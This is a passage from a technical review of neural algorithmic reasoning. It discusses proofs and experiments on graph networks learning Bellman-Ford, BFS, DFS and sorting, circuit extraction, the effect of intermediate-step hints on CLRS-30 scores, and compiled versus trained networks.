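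The nonlinearity can also go into the input. In a task about bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues computed a force term for each pair of bodies in advance. This added no information but made the remaining steps nearly linear, and the network did better on unfamiliar masses and distances. Either way, the designer has to know which nonlinear operation the task needs. For shortest paths, the benefit of building in the nonlinearity remained a hypothesis supported by experiments, since their proof for graph networks covered only the one-step task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has.

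### A proof for Bellman-Ford

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, supplied a proof for shortest paths. Each layer of their network computes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}^{(\ell)}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, e_{uv}\big),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big),$$

where $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small ReLU networks. A node counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so it can keep its current value. The starting values are Bellman-Ford's own, with $\beta$, a number larger than all the edge weights together, standing in for infinity. Each layer has its own weights, and the network's task is to carry out a fixed number $K$ of Bellman-Ford steps.

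The simplest version has one layer and five parameters:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,e_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. This is exactly one step of Bellman-Ford if $wp = 1$, $wq = 1$ and $wb + c = 0$, as long as $w$ is positive and $b$ isn't negative. Many settings satisfy these conditions. Take $p = q = 0.5$, $w = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = -2$, and consider the second step at node B in the five-node graph described earlier. B's own value is 4, the route through A has length 0 + 4 = 4, and the route through C has length 1 + 2 = 3. The inner function turns these into 3, 3 and 2.5. The minimum is 2.5, and 2 × 2.5 − 2 = 3, the correct distance.

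Eight small training graphs are enough to force the conditions. Four of them have a single edge leading from the source, with a different weight $a$ in each, and the right answer at the far end is $a$. When the ReLUs are active, the output there is $wq\,a + (wb + c)$. This is a line in $a$, so correct answers at two different weights force the slope $wq$ to be 1 and the intercept $wb + c$ to be 0. There are four graphs rather than two because a network with the wrong weights can output a constant on some graphs, either because the minimum falls on the placeholder $\beta$ or because a ReLU is stuck at zero. Each of these constants can be the right answer for at most one weight. The other four graphs have a second edge, of weight 0, so the output at the far node must equal its neighbour's distance, which fixes $wp$ at 1.

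An approximate fit is also enough. If the error at every node of the eight graphs is below $\epsilon/20$, for some $\epsilon$ less than 1, then on any graph the output differs from the correct value by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of that value, plus $\epsilon$.

A large network has far more than five parameters, and many settings that fit the training graphs could fail elsewhere. Nerem and colleagues rule these out by charging for every weight that isn't zero:

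$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{G}\sum_{v}\big|\text{correct distance} - h_v\big| + \eta\,\|\theta\|_0.$$

Here $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in all the training graphs together, $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero parameters, and $\eta$ is the price of each. Let the network have $L$ layers, with $L \ge K$, and let its modules have $m$ layers each. The theorem requires

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)}.$$

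If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, then on every graph with non-negative weights adding up to less than $\beta$,

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\,d_v \le h_v \le (1 + M\epsilon)\,d_v,$$

where $d_v$ is the distance that $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford would give. The number of nodes in the graph appears nowhere in the bound. (The proof in the appendix actually arrives at $2M\epsilon$.) For a two-layer network with two-layer modules and two steps, the conditions keep the error under 10% even on the looser bound, and it shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum.

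The proof works by counting parameters. Implementing Bellman-Ford takes only $mL + mK + K$ nonzero weights. The $L$ update modules each pass one number through $m$ layers, which takes $mL$ weights in total. In $K$ of the network's layers, the aggregation module also passes one number through $m$ layers and uses one extra weight to add the edge length to the distance. This takes another $mK + K$ weights. Any spare layers copy their input.

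Two of the training graphs show that fewer nonzero weights would not be enough. The first has a single edge of weight 1, and its two nodes should end with the values 0 and 1. If any update module outputs a constant, the two nodes become identical at that layer and stay identical, so every layer of every update module needs a nonzero weight. The second has two parallel chains, with edges of weight 0 along each chain and edges of weight 1 crossing between them. The end of the source's chain is at distance 0, and the end of the other chain is at distance 1. A network can give these two nodes different values only if at least $K$ layers use both the neighbour's value and the edge weight.

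Confusing either pair of nodes adds at least $1/M$ to the loss, while all the necessary weights together cost less than half of that. Saving weights by getting these graphs wrong is therefore never worthwhile. One unnecessary weight costs $\eta$, which is more than $\epsilon$, so a network within $\epsilon$ of the minimum can't have any. With exactly the minimum number of weights, the whole network reduces to

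$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, e_{uv}\big).$$

The remaining training graphs are short paths with various weights, and they force the scale factors $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ to cancel by the last step. The factors needn't cancel earlier, so a two-step network may store three times the true distance after its first step and divide by three in its second. Its intermediate states then match Bellman-Ford's only under a mapping that accounts for the scaling.

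### What the guarantee leaves open

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights, because that number doesn't change smoothly. Nerem and colleagues instead used an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and tends to push unneeded ones towards zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work, but anyone can check afterwards by calculating the original loss of the trained network. The researchers report that their L1-trained networks met the theorem's condition.

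The penalty made a large difference that the training error didn't reveal. Two one-layer networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, both reached a training error of 0.002. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the relative error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. For two-layer networks that had learned two steps, the figures were 0.006 and 0.288. Nerem and colleagues also ran these two-layer networks three times in a row, to compute six steps, on sparse random graphs:

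| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, L1 penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
| Six steps, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Graph size had little effect on a single run of either network, as expected, because a two-step network can only use information from within two hops. Running the networks repeatedly was a harder test, and the unpenalized network's errors grew three- to fivefold. The penalty's advantage was less clear when the researchers passed only one number per node between layers instead of eight. In that case, the penalty reduced the six-step error on 1,000 nodes by a little under half, from 0.0367 to 0.0199.

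The fixed number of steps is a real restriction. In the 800-node Delaunay graphs mentioned earlier, the farthest node was about 17 hops away, so a two-step network would have to run at least nine times. The theorem applies to each run separately, and relative errors can compound, so an error of 1% per run could reach about 9% after nine runs.

The training set also has to contain the graphs that the proof uses, and adding other graphs weakens the bound by increasing $M$. Someone who already knew Bellman-Ford chose those graphs and the minimum in the architecture. The result is therefore a way to make a network learn a known algorithm reliably, and it helps much less when nobody can write down the intended procedure.

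### Ten connections out of 18,240

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-step experiment with a network of this kind that has 18,240 connections, and searched it for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. Their method runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, in which every edge weight is 0 and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output, and averages the estimates over nodes and graphs. It then takes the highest-scoring connections and adds a complete path from input to output through each one, so that the circuit can run on its own.

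The circuit for Bellman-Ford had 10 connections, the theoretical minimum (the formula gives 4 + 4 + 2 for $m = L = K = 2$). The circuit alone had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit from the full network raised the loss to about 21,871, though the exact size of this number means little because the loss divides by the predicted distance and becomes very large when predictions are close to zero. Four more networks with different starting weights contained equivalent circuits made of different neurons. Ranking connections by the size of their weights was enough to find the same ten, so the L1 penalty had already largely isolated the circuit.

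The circuit reached this size well after the network had learned to generalize. The full network did well on larger graphs by about epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the smallest adequate circuit that He and colleagues show had 73 connections. It had 31 at epoch 2,000 and 10 by epoch 3,000. Unlike the networks that first memorize modular sums and later learn a rule to replace them, this one seems to have had a working rule early and then trimmed it. The early network had too many nonzero weights for the theorem to apply, even though its test results were already good, so a network that fails the theorem's condition is not necessarily wrong.

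Another version of the experiment qualifies the claim that designers must build in the minimum. He and colleagues had at first left nodes out of their own neighbourhoods, so the network had to learn for itself to compare a node's current distance with the best route through a neighbour. It did so with the identity

$$\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b),$$

in a circuit of 17 connections that took about 18,000 epochs to reach its final form. The weights it used for $a$ and $b$ inside the ReLU were 0.5905 and −0.6102 instead of equal and opposite, so it switched over when the neighbour's route was about 3% longer than the node's own. This doesn't contradict the theorem on straight lines, because the minimum of two numbers is itself linear along any ray from the origin. The architecture still supplied the harder operation, a minimum over any number of neighbours.

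### Shared circuits

He and colleagues also trained one network on seven graph tasks at once. Its processor had 99,712 connections and took a maximum over messages. The network trained on graphs with up to 16 nodes. On test graphs with 80 nodes, its accuracy ranged from 98% on BFS to 36% on DFS, with about 82% on both Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm. For each task, the researchers extracted a circuit with less than 1% of the connections. The circuits for Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra and Prim's spanning-tree algorithm, all of which use edge weights, overlapped strongly. So did the circuits for DFS and for two tasks that textbooks solve with DFS: finding nodes whose removal would split the graph, and finding edges whose removal would split it.

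This overlap may explain why training on related algorithms together sometimes improves results on each, as Veličković and colleagues found for BFS and Bellman-Ford in 2019. The overlap is weaker evidence about which algorithms the network runs. A network that scores 36% on DFS isn't executing DFS, so its three overlapping circuits must share something other than DFS.

### Reachability read off the distance

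The clearest case of sharing comes from a smaller experiment. He and colleagues added a second output to the two-step Bellman-Ford network to report whether BFS would reach each node within two steps. Each node also received an extra input bit, 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. The trained network scored 100% for reachability on test graphs of up to 200 nodes, although its training graphs had at most six. By the usual standard, it had learned BFS.

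But the circuit for both tasks together had only 11 connections, and it was almost identical to the circuit for Bellman-Ford alone. The network computed reachability as

$$y = -0.2927\,d + 2.6463,$$

where $d$ is the value of an internal neuron that tracks the shortest-path distance. A positive $y$ means "reached". Unreached nodes still carry the placeholder for infinity, which was 1,000 in this experiment, so their output is strongly negative. The network never spreads a "reached" bit from neighbour to neighbour, as BFS does.

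The output changes sign at $d = 2.6463 / 0.2927 \approx 9.04$. The neuron's units may differ from those of the edge weights by a constant factor, which He and colleagues don't give. If the factor is 1, the cut-off is just above the longest distance in the hand-picked training paths, 4 + 5 = 9. That match is suggestive, but the training set also included a few paths with random weights of unstated size.

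The shortcut should then fail on any node that is easy to reach but far away. Multiplying every edge weight by 10 changes nothing for BFS, which ignores weights, but it changes the network's answers. These are the results for the five-node example after two steps, again taking the factor to be 1:

| Node | BFS: reached? | Distance | Network's output | Distance, weights × 10 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
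| A | yes | 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| B | yes | 3 | 1.77 | 30 | −6.13 |
| C | yes | 1 | 2.35 | 10 | −0.28 |
| D | yes | 5 | 1.18 | 50 | −11.99 |
| E | no | 1,000 | −290 | 1,000 | −290 |

With the original weights, all five answers are right. With the larger weights, the formula labels B, C and D unreachable, even though B and C are direct neighbours of the source. A different factor would move the cut-off but not remove it. The circuit alone scored 98.3% on reachability, so other connections must contribute something, and the full network might behave a little differently from the formula. A single long edge from the source would still be an easy way to test this.

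He and colleagues say that even a large out-of-distribution test set does not reveal the shortcut. That is true of their test set, but mainly because it varied the size and shape of the graphs rather than the lengths of the paths. Many of the larger graphs were also dense. A complete graph of 200 nodes has 199 routes of at most two edges from the source to any other node, and the shortest of so many is likely to be short. The shortcut is therefore less likely to fail on larger graphs of this kind.

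The shortcut is sound in principle, because a node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite. A cut-off just below 1,000 would have been correct for every graph whose paths are shorter than that. The hand-picked training paths contain nothing between 9 and 1,000, so a good cut-off and a bad one fit them equally well. The L1 penalty probably encouraged the shortcut too, because a separate BFS circuit would have needed several more connections, while reading reachability off the distance took only one. The same penalty makes it possible to prove that a network trained on Bellman-Ford alone learns the algorithm, but it also favours reusing Bellman-Ford for tasks it doesn't quite fit.

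Adding training graphs with distant but reachable nodes would probably raise the cut-off. Using BFS's intermediate steps as training targets might not raise it, because finite distances match BFS's states at every step, so the same shortcut would reproduce all those targets on graphs with short paths.

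## Training on the algorithm's intermediate steps

Networks trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps, called hints, have often done worse on large inputs than networks trained only on answers, even though hints seem like they should rule out most shortcuts. Most shortcuts, unlike the reachability shortcut, depart from the reference algorithm's states at some step. A network trained without hints now has the highest average score on CLRS-30. Hints have helped most in networks that can reach the answer only through the predicted steps.

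### The hint loss and teacher forcing

Most algorithms have several hints at each step. DFS in CLRS-30 has ten, including each node's predecessor, its colour (unvisited, in progress or finished) and the time of its discovery. With a separate term for each hint, the training loss introduced earlier becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \sum_k \ell_k\big(\hat h_k^{(t)},\, h_k^{(t)}\big),$$

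where $h_k^{(t)}$ is the true value of hint $k$ at step $t$ and $\hat h_k^{(t)}$ is the network's prediction. Each hint has its own decoder and its own error measure $\ell_k$, usually cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers.

In the five-node example, D is two hops from the start, so its BFS bit should be 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 2. A network that marked everything within two hops at step 1 could still finish with the right answer and almost no output loss. But if it gave D a 90% chance of being reached at step 1, the cross-entropy for that bit would be $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If it gave D a 10% chance, the loss would be only about 0.1. Gradient descent should therefore push the network towards marking nodes one hop at a time.

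Hints also distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) point out that BFS and DFS give the same pointers on any tree, because every node points to its parent. Without hints, the benchmark's four sorting algorithms become a single task, and its 30 tasks shrink to 24. Researchers also expected hints to help with larger inputs. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) write that the prevailing hypothesis was that predicting hints would constrain the network's internal representations and prevent overfitting.

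Teacher forcing means that, during training, each step receives the true hints from the previous step instead of the network's own predictions. Suppose a network running Bellman-Ford predicts 4.3 instead of 4 for node B at step 1. With teacher forcing, step 2 still starts from 4, so the network trains on correct inputs. Without it, step 2 starts from 4.3, so the network has to compute from its own error, as it will at test time.

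DFS seems to need teacher forcing, even though Ibarz and colleagues trained without it. In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković, 2023), a DFS network trained with teacher forcing, receiving the true hints half the time, scored 98.0% on graphs of 32 nodes, the largest training size, and 73.0% on graphs of 96 nodes. Without teacher forcing, the same design scored 71.7% and 43.9%. The lower score at 32 nodes shows that teacher forcing helped the network learn the task itself, before any test on larger graphs.

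### Better answers without hints

Mahdavi and colleagues took the published scores of three CLRS-30 architectures trained with hints, and reran the same configurations with the hints turned off. On the 64-node test inputs, the average rose from 51.0% to 60.0% for the network that takes the maximum over messages. It rose from 52.3% to 57.0% for a network that sends messages only along edges in the input and the hints, and from 44.7% to 49.5% for one that uses attention. Removing hints improved the score on 22, 20 and 16 of the 30 algorithms respectively. These are some of the results for the network that takes the maximum:

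| Algorithm | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 10.9% | 63.7% |
| Quicksort | 11.3% | 58.3% |
| Jarvis march (outline of a set of points) | 34.9% | 95.5% |
| Strongly connected components | 24.4% | 53.7% |
| DFS | 6.5% | 15.3% |
| BFS | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Bellman-Ford | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) | 72.7% | 30.4% |
| Binary search | 36.8% | 7.1% |

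The averages make the effect look more general than it is. The four sorting tasks account for about 60% of this network's nine-point gain, and without hints they are one task counted four times. Hints helped a lot with bridges and binary search but made little difference to BFS and Bellman-Ford.

On validation inputs, which were the same size as the training inputs, all three architectures instead averaged higher with hints. The network that takes the maximum averaged 96.6% with hints and 93.8% without, and the one with attention averaged 95.7% with hints and 78.8% without. So hints helped the networks learn the tasks at the training size, but the benefit didn't carry over to larger inputs.

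Mahdavi and colleagues tried several ways to make hints useful, mostly on DFS. They trained each step independently of the earlier ones, rounded the hidden states to discrete values, and used the hints only to mark which parts of the state should change. None of these methods beat training without hints. When they kept only some of the DFS hints, accuracy rose as they removed more, but it never exceeded the accuracy of training without hints.

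Networks trained without hints scored higher, but they hadn't necessarily found a sound algorithm. After other improvements, including 100 times as much training data, one such network scored 98.7% on bridges. But the bridges in the test graphs were mostly in chains hanging off the main part. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built 1,000 pairs of harder graphs. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined two dense clusters, so that edge was a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the clusters, so the first was not a bridge. Guessing would get both graphs right 25% of the time, but the network did so for only seven pairs, or 0.7%. A score that far below chance suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer for both graphs, perhaps because it had learned to look for dead ends.

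### Inputs that share a next step

Bevilacqua and colleagues kept the hints but stopped using them as ordinary prediction targets. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that one step of an algorithm usually depends on only a small part of its input. Bubble sort starts on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3] by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. On [2, 5, 1, 3], it compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place. A network that executes bubble sort should therefore treat the first two lists alike at this step, even though one is longer.

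For each training input, they built an enlarged copy on which the algorithm would take the same steps up to a randomly chosen point. In DFS, for example, they could add nodes that the search would not visit until later. If the next step makes node 2 the parent of node 4, the new loss trains the network to represent that choice similarly in the original and the copy, and differently from every other possible parent. The copies had at most one node more than the largest training input, so the method didn't work simply by training the network on bigger examples.

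On heapsort, the score rose from 32.1% with ordinary hint prediction to 95.2%. But a network trained without any hints scored 68.5%, so dropping the hints would have achieved more than half of that improvement. Extra hints that reverse each pointer also contributed, since adding them to the ordinary baseline raised its score to 49.1%.

Across the 17 algorithms compared, the average score was 78.9% with ordinary hint prediction, 83.2% without hints and 93.0% with Hint-ReLIC. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than the network without hints on every algorithm except BFS and binary search. This is good evidence that hints contain useful information about larger inputs and that training with the usual loss makes poor use of it.

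### Inputs that share every step

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, used a related idea without any hints. They noticed that in earlier comparisons, turning off the hints had also removed the stage in which the network decodes its state into hints and encodes them again for the next step. They restored that stage but did not specify what the network should use it for. They also removed the numbers giving each item's position from tasks whose answers don't depend on them. With these changes, the score for sorting without hints rose to 90.7%, up from between 68.5% and 81.3%, depending on which algorithm had set the number of steps.

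They then added a loss based on pairs of inputs that share every step. Any sorting algorithm that works by comparing items does the same thing to [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] and [90, 20, 41, 33, 7], because the items are in the same relative order. Let $f_t(X,i)$ be the network's representation of item $i$ after step $t$, and let $X'$ be the second list of the pair. Up to notation, the added loss at each step is

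$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',j)\big)},$$

where $\phi$ is a learned measure of similarity. The loss is small when each item resembles its counterpart in the other list more than it resembles anything else there. The network is free to use any sorting method that depends only on relative order.

This raised the sorting score to 98.7%. The table compares it with the other approaches, all tested on inputs of 64 nodes:

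| Algorithm | Predicting hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 98.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest paths) | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 87.1% |

The paired inputs are hard to construct for many problems, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used them only for sorting, searching, spanning trees and finding a minimum. The pairs made almost no difference for spanning trees. For strongly connected components and Floyd-Warshall, the figures in the last column come from the architectural changes alone, and Hint-ReLIC was clearly better on both.

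Sorting may gain so much from dropping hints because of how the benchmark represents the answer. Each item must point to its predecessor in sorted order, the largest item smaller than itself. In a network where every item can send messages to every other, all the items could in principle find their predecessors in one round. This works for lists of any length, while the insertion-sort hints spread the work over many rounds. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova decoded the intermediate states of their network on 64 items, nearly all the final pointers were already in place after the first few steps.

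Their network trained on insertion-sort hints updated its pointers in a more sequential order. Even so, the pointers it predicted as hints were poorly related to the ones it finally gave as its answer. The researchers suggest that a network can treat the hints and the answer as two separate tasks. (The reasoning that a language model writes out can come apart from its answer in a similar way.)

### Current scores

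Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, raised the average over all 30 tasks from 83.63% to 87.11%. Their network still predicts the next step's hints, but it must also recover the current hints from their encoded form, so the encoder can't discard information that the algorithm needs. Much of the improvement depended on a more powerful encoder, because adding the new loss to the usual linear encoder helped only slightly.

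A second version, which hides some of the hints and trains the encoder to infer them from the rest, averaged 88.41%. In DFS, for instance, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be in progress. The average is slightly inflated because Huang and colleagues tried five levels of hiding and reported the best results.

Changes in architecture have had a larger effect. In *GraphIR* (2026), an architecture found by automated search on DFS averaged 89.21% across the benchmark. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.64% with a network that keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes instead of one for every node. The network updates the vector for $(i,k)$ by combining those for $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ for every $j$, much as a route from $i$ to $k$ can go through $j$. Removing hints improved results on most tasks, and also on inputs of up to 256 nodes.

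*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the highest average, also using a state for every pair and training on answers alone. Separate networks for each task averaged 97.04%, and a single network for all 30 averaged 97.20%. Mohsenvand notes that ten of FloydNet's 30 scores came from training with hints, and that FloydNet's average without any hints was about 2.2 points below his own 97.04%, which puts it near 94.8%. Hints therefore added a little under two points when FloydNet used them only where they helped. A version of Mohsenvand's network with different settings for different tasks reached 97.98%, although he chose some of those settings after seeing results.

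Hints are therefore no longer necessary for a high average on CLRS-30, but these scores measure only answers. Yu and colleagues examined FloydNet's layers as it searched for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The layers appeared to update a running best stretch, as the textbook algorithm does. They caution that this match alone doesn't show that the network executes the algorithm.

### Sorted by step 4

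A network can be trained on hints and still not follow them, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos found with insertion sort. They trained the official CLRS-30 baseline and recorded its output loss and hint loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss stayed almost flat. The network's accuracy on a representative hint was low at every step.

The early sorting described above, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos call rush-to-output behaviour, began almost immediately. When they decoded the hidden states for the 64 lists of 16 items, 5 lists were fully sorted after step 2, 13 after step 3 and 32 after step 4. Half were therefore sorted ten steps before the first reference run finished, at step 14.

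The evidence about the losses is weaker than the evidence about the early answers. The loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, while 10,000 is usual for this benchmark, so the hint loss might have fallen later. This is plausible because Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, which trained for up to 10,000 steps, behaved more sequentially. But their network also had a different architecture, and they tested it on longer lists, so the two results are hard to compare. In both studies, though, the network's answer need not come from its predicted hints.

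The early answers don't show which method the network used instead. It could have found all the predecessors in parallel, or used a cruder method that improves a rough order over a few rounds.

### A sorter that needs its hints

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then designed a network in which the hints would be hard to avoid. It represents the list as a chain, so a number can move only one place per step. Each position holds a number and one of six labels, which mark roles such as the two items being compared, the item to be inserted, and the item after that. After every step, the network has to convert each position's vector back into one of these labels, and only the labels and numbers pass to the next step.

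The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbours as an input, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers. It learns when to swap two neighbours and how the labels should change. Training uses teacher forcing throughout, with separate losses for the labels and the numbers at every step. At test time, the network runs on its own predictions.

To decide when to start inserting the next number, the network needs information from a distant part of the list. Suppose the list is [2, 5, 4, 3, 1] and the network is inserting the 4. It swaps 4 with 5, then compares 4 with 2 and finds that no swap is needed. The insertion is finished, so the network should move on to the 3, which is in fourth place. But the last comparison was between the first and second places, and the fourth place receives messages only from its neighbours. The network therefore has a virtual node, an extra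 node that collects information from every pair of neighbours and broadcasts a summary to the whole list.

When an additional loss trained this node to predict whether the current insertion was finished, the network learned from lists of 16 items to sort every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items, and all its intermediate labels were correct. Without that loss, it sorted none of the lists, even at length 16, although the architecture and the losses for labels and numbers were the same.

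Mylonas and Spyropoulos had expected those other losses to be enough, since the labels can't all be right unless the virtual node sends the right signal. They don't establish why the virtual node failed to learn. One possible reason is that the signal rarely changes. Sorting 16 random numbers takes 60 swaps on average but finishes only 15 insertions. A virtual node that always signalled "continue" would be right roughly four times out of five, and most labels would be right even when its signal was wrong. The network would still never sort a list, because it would get stuck on the first insertion.

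### Why hints matter in one design and not another

In the CLRS-30 baseline, the network decodes the final answer from the hidden state, which can carry any information from step to step. Every item can exchange messages with every other, and the network receives the original input again at each step. Separate decoders predict the hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps, so the answer can be right even when the hint predictions are bad and the hint loss stays high. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the output loss through a shortcut while making little progress on the hints.

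The discrete sorter has no such route. The sorted list is the order of the numbers after all the swaps, and the labels determine which swaps happen, so a wrong label soon produces a wrong answer. Its training also requires intermediate targets. Every training step starts from the correct state, so no error signal travels back from the finished list through the earlier steps. The model has to learn everything a step must compute from that step's targets, and the targets for the labels and numbers evidently weren't enough to teach the virtual node what to compute.

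Results on DFS support the same explanation. Jürß and colleagues changed the hints so that most of them describe only the node the search is visiting. They also built up the final answer from the predicted hints, one pointer at a time, instead of decoding it all at the end. An earlier design with the original hints scored 53.9% on 96-node graphs. These two changes raised the score to 78.7% with an ordinary hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with a stack for each node, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, raised it to 100%. The network learned from an additional hint when to store and retrieve information.

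In a version with one stack for the whole graph, going back to decoding the answer at the end cut the score from 73.0% to 25.1%. Part of that drop probably came from a lack of memory, since the whole answer had to fit in the stack. But the drop is also consistent with the idea that hints help most when the answer is built from them.

To make the answer depend on hints, the designer has to know the algorithm in detail and choose a suitable set of states, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge about their own network. This still doesn't guarantee correctness, since the BFS networks that fitted every training hint failed on deep graphs.

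Networks with discrete states don't always need hints, either. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's later discrete networks were perfect on several graph algorithms when trained with hints. Without hints, according to Mohsenvand, they labelled only 79% of nodes correctly on BFS. But one version of Mohsenvand's network, which passes only the yes-or-no results of comparisons from step to step, learned from answers alone. It was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 CLRS-30 tasks whose answers depend only on how numbers compare.

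Two differences from the discrete sorter probably explain this. During training, the error in the final answer of Mohsenvand's network reaches all the earlier steps, because the gradient calculation treats each hard yes-or-no choice as a smooth curve. His network can also give its bits any meaning that helps, whereas the sorter has to use the labels its designers chose. That freedom lets the network get the right answer without hints, but it also means that nothing in the training requires its steps to match the textbook's.

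## Learned networks compared with compiled ones

Saldyt and Kambhampati compared the steps of trained networks with those of networks that run the textbook algorithm by construction. They built the second kind with neural compilation, which calculates a network's weights directly from a program, without training. The trained networks worked differently from the compiled ones even when their answers were good, and they failed at DFS on larger graphs. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent learns parallel algorithms much more easily than sequential ones. The evidence partly supports this, but some other networks have learned DFS perfectly.

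### Writing Bellman-Ford into the weights

The compiled Bellman-Ford network gives every node a hidden state of four numbers:

$$h = [\text{distance},\ \text{visited},\ \text{predecessor},\ \text{identity}].$$

The identity is the node's place in the node order, scaled between 0 and 1. In the five-node example, nodes A to E have identities 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After the first step, B has distance 4 and predecessor A, so its state is [4, 1, 0, 0.2].

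At each step, a node takes the shortest route through the neighbours that the search has already reached. It stores the route's length and the neighbour's identity, and marks itself as visited. In the second step, B takes the route through C (length 3) instead of the direct one (length 4). D doesn't count yet because its visited mark is still 0. B's state becomes [3, 1, 0.4, 0.2].

The network makes this selection with attention, which normally produces a weighted average over neighbours. In simplified form, the weight on neighbour $j$ is

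$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-c(d_j + e_j)}}{\sum_k e^{-c(d_k + e_k)}},$$

where $d_j$ is the neighbour's distance and $e_j$ is the edge weight. A large constant $c$ turns the average into a minimum. With $c = 1$, B would give C a weight of 0.73 and compute a distance of 3.27. With $c = 10$, it would compute 3.00005.

Finally, the decoder converts the predecessor number into a node by choosing the nearest identity. Storing a node's identity as one number is compact but fragile. If the edge B–C weighed 2.99, the two routes to B would have lengths 4 and 3.99. With $c = 10$, attention would split almost evenly between A and C, and the predecessor number would be 0.21, which is closest to B's own identity. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this dependence on single numbers the scalar bottleneck.

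The compiled BFS network is almost the same, but it doesn't track distances, and it selects the reached neighbour with the lowest identity. Either algorithm fits in a network with about 500 parameters. Saldyt and Kambhampati also extended the Bellman-Ford weights to a network with the usual 128 numbers per node.

### What gradient descent found instead

A compiled network proves that an architecture can implement the algorithm, so if training doesn't find it, the problem must lie in the training. The distinction is useful because, as Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues point out in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, theoretical work often covers only what graph networks can express.

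The proof doesn't fully cover the networks that Saldyt and Kambhampati trained, though. To make compilation easier, they added edge weights to the messages and a bias matrix to the attention. They consider neither change strictly necessary, but the matrix has a fixed size, so a network with it works for only one size of graph. Their compiled programs also don't include DFS, so for that algorithm the argument has to rely on theory. One example is a 2024 proof by de Luca and Fountoulakis, cited by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, that transformer-based networks can simulate graph algorithms up to the limits of numerical precision.

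The smallest networks provide the clearest evidence of a training problem. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained networks with four numbers per node from 1,024 random starting points. With the modified architecture, the Bellman-Ford networks averaged 74.4% and the best reached 88.8%, although weights that run the algorithm exactly were available. Without the modifications, they averaged 39.0% and the best reached 59.1%.

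They also trained full-sized graph attention networks, with at least 128 runs for each algorithm, on graphs of up to 16 nodes. These are the scores on larger graphs:

| Training | BFS | Bellman-Ford | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces, average | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| With traces, best run | 99.7% | 92.2% | 21.0% |
| Without traces, average | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |
| Without traces, best run | 100% | 91.8% | 20.6% |

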